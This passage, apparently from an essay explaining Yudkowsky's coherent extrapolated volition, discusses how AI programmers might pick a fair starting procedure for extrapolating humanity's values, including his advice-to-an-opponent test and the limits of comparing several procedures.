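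Amending the procedure later works best when people notice a mistake and can still correct it. It protects them less if the first procedure has already influenced what they regard as a mistake, or has left out the people who would have objected.

### Accepting a starting point

It may be unreasonable to demand a neutral starting point. Parents, schools and parliaments all begin with values that nobody chose by a neutral method, and people still criticise and improve those values. Yudkowsky thought the programmers' choices would make a huge difference to the future, but that a bird singing outside their window might too. He asked only that the programmers not use their position to favour themselves.

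Yudkowsky proposed that a programmer building a powerful AI should consider what advice she would give to someone whose values she found abhorrent, if he was about to build one and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. She should then follow that advice herself. Yudkowsky imagined exchanging advice with programmers from al-Qaeda. Each side would tell the other not to trust its present opinions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation.

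He also thought programmers should have about three attempts at finding an acceptable starting point. Picking one option out of three gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, while picking one out of sixteen gives them 4 bits, and by then they may just be looking for the answer they wanted.

The test excludes rules that openly favour their author but allows many others. Yudkowsky's imaginary terrorists want the AI to extrapolate at least to a medium distance, because they expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then. Other programmers might sincerely disagree about whether to include children.

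Whether the remaining freedom does harm depends on how much the results differ. Developers could run ten reasonable procedures on the same evidence and compare them. If all ten led to the conclusion that people wouldn't want a famine, the AI could act on that without anyone deciding which procedure was best. If the results split five to five over how much to sacrifice for people not yet born, somebody would have to choose. But agreement wouldn't prove that the procedures were fair, because somebody also picked the ten. For example, ten procedures drawn up by the voters of 1800 might have agreed almost perfectly while all leaving women out.
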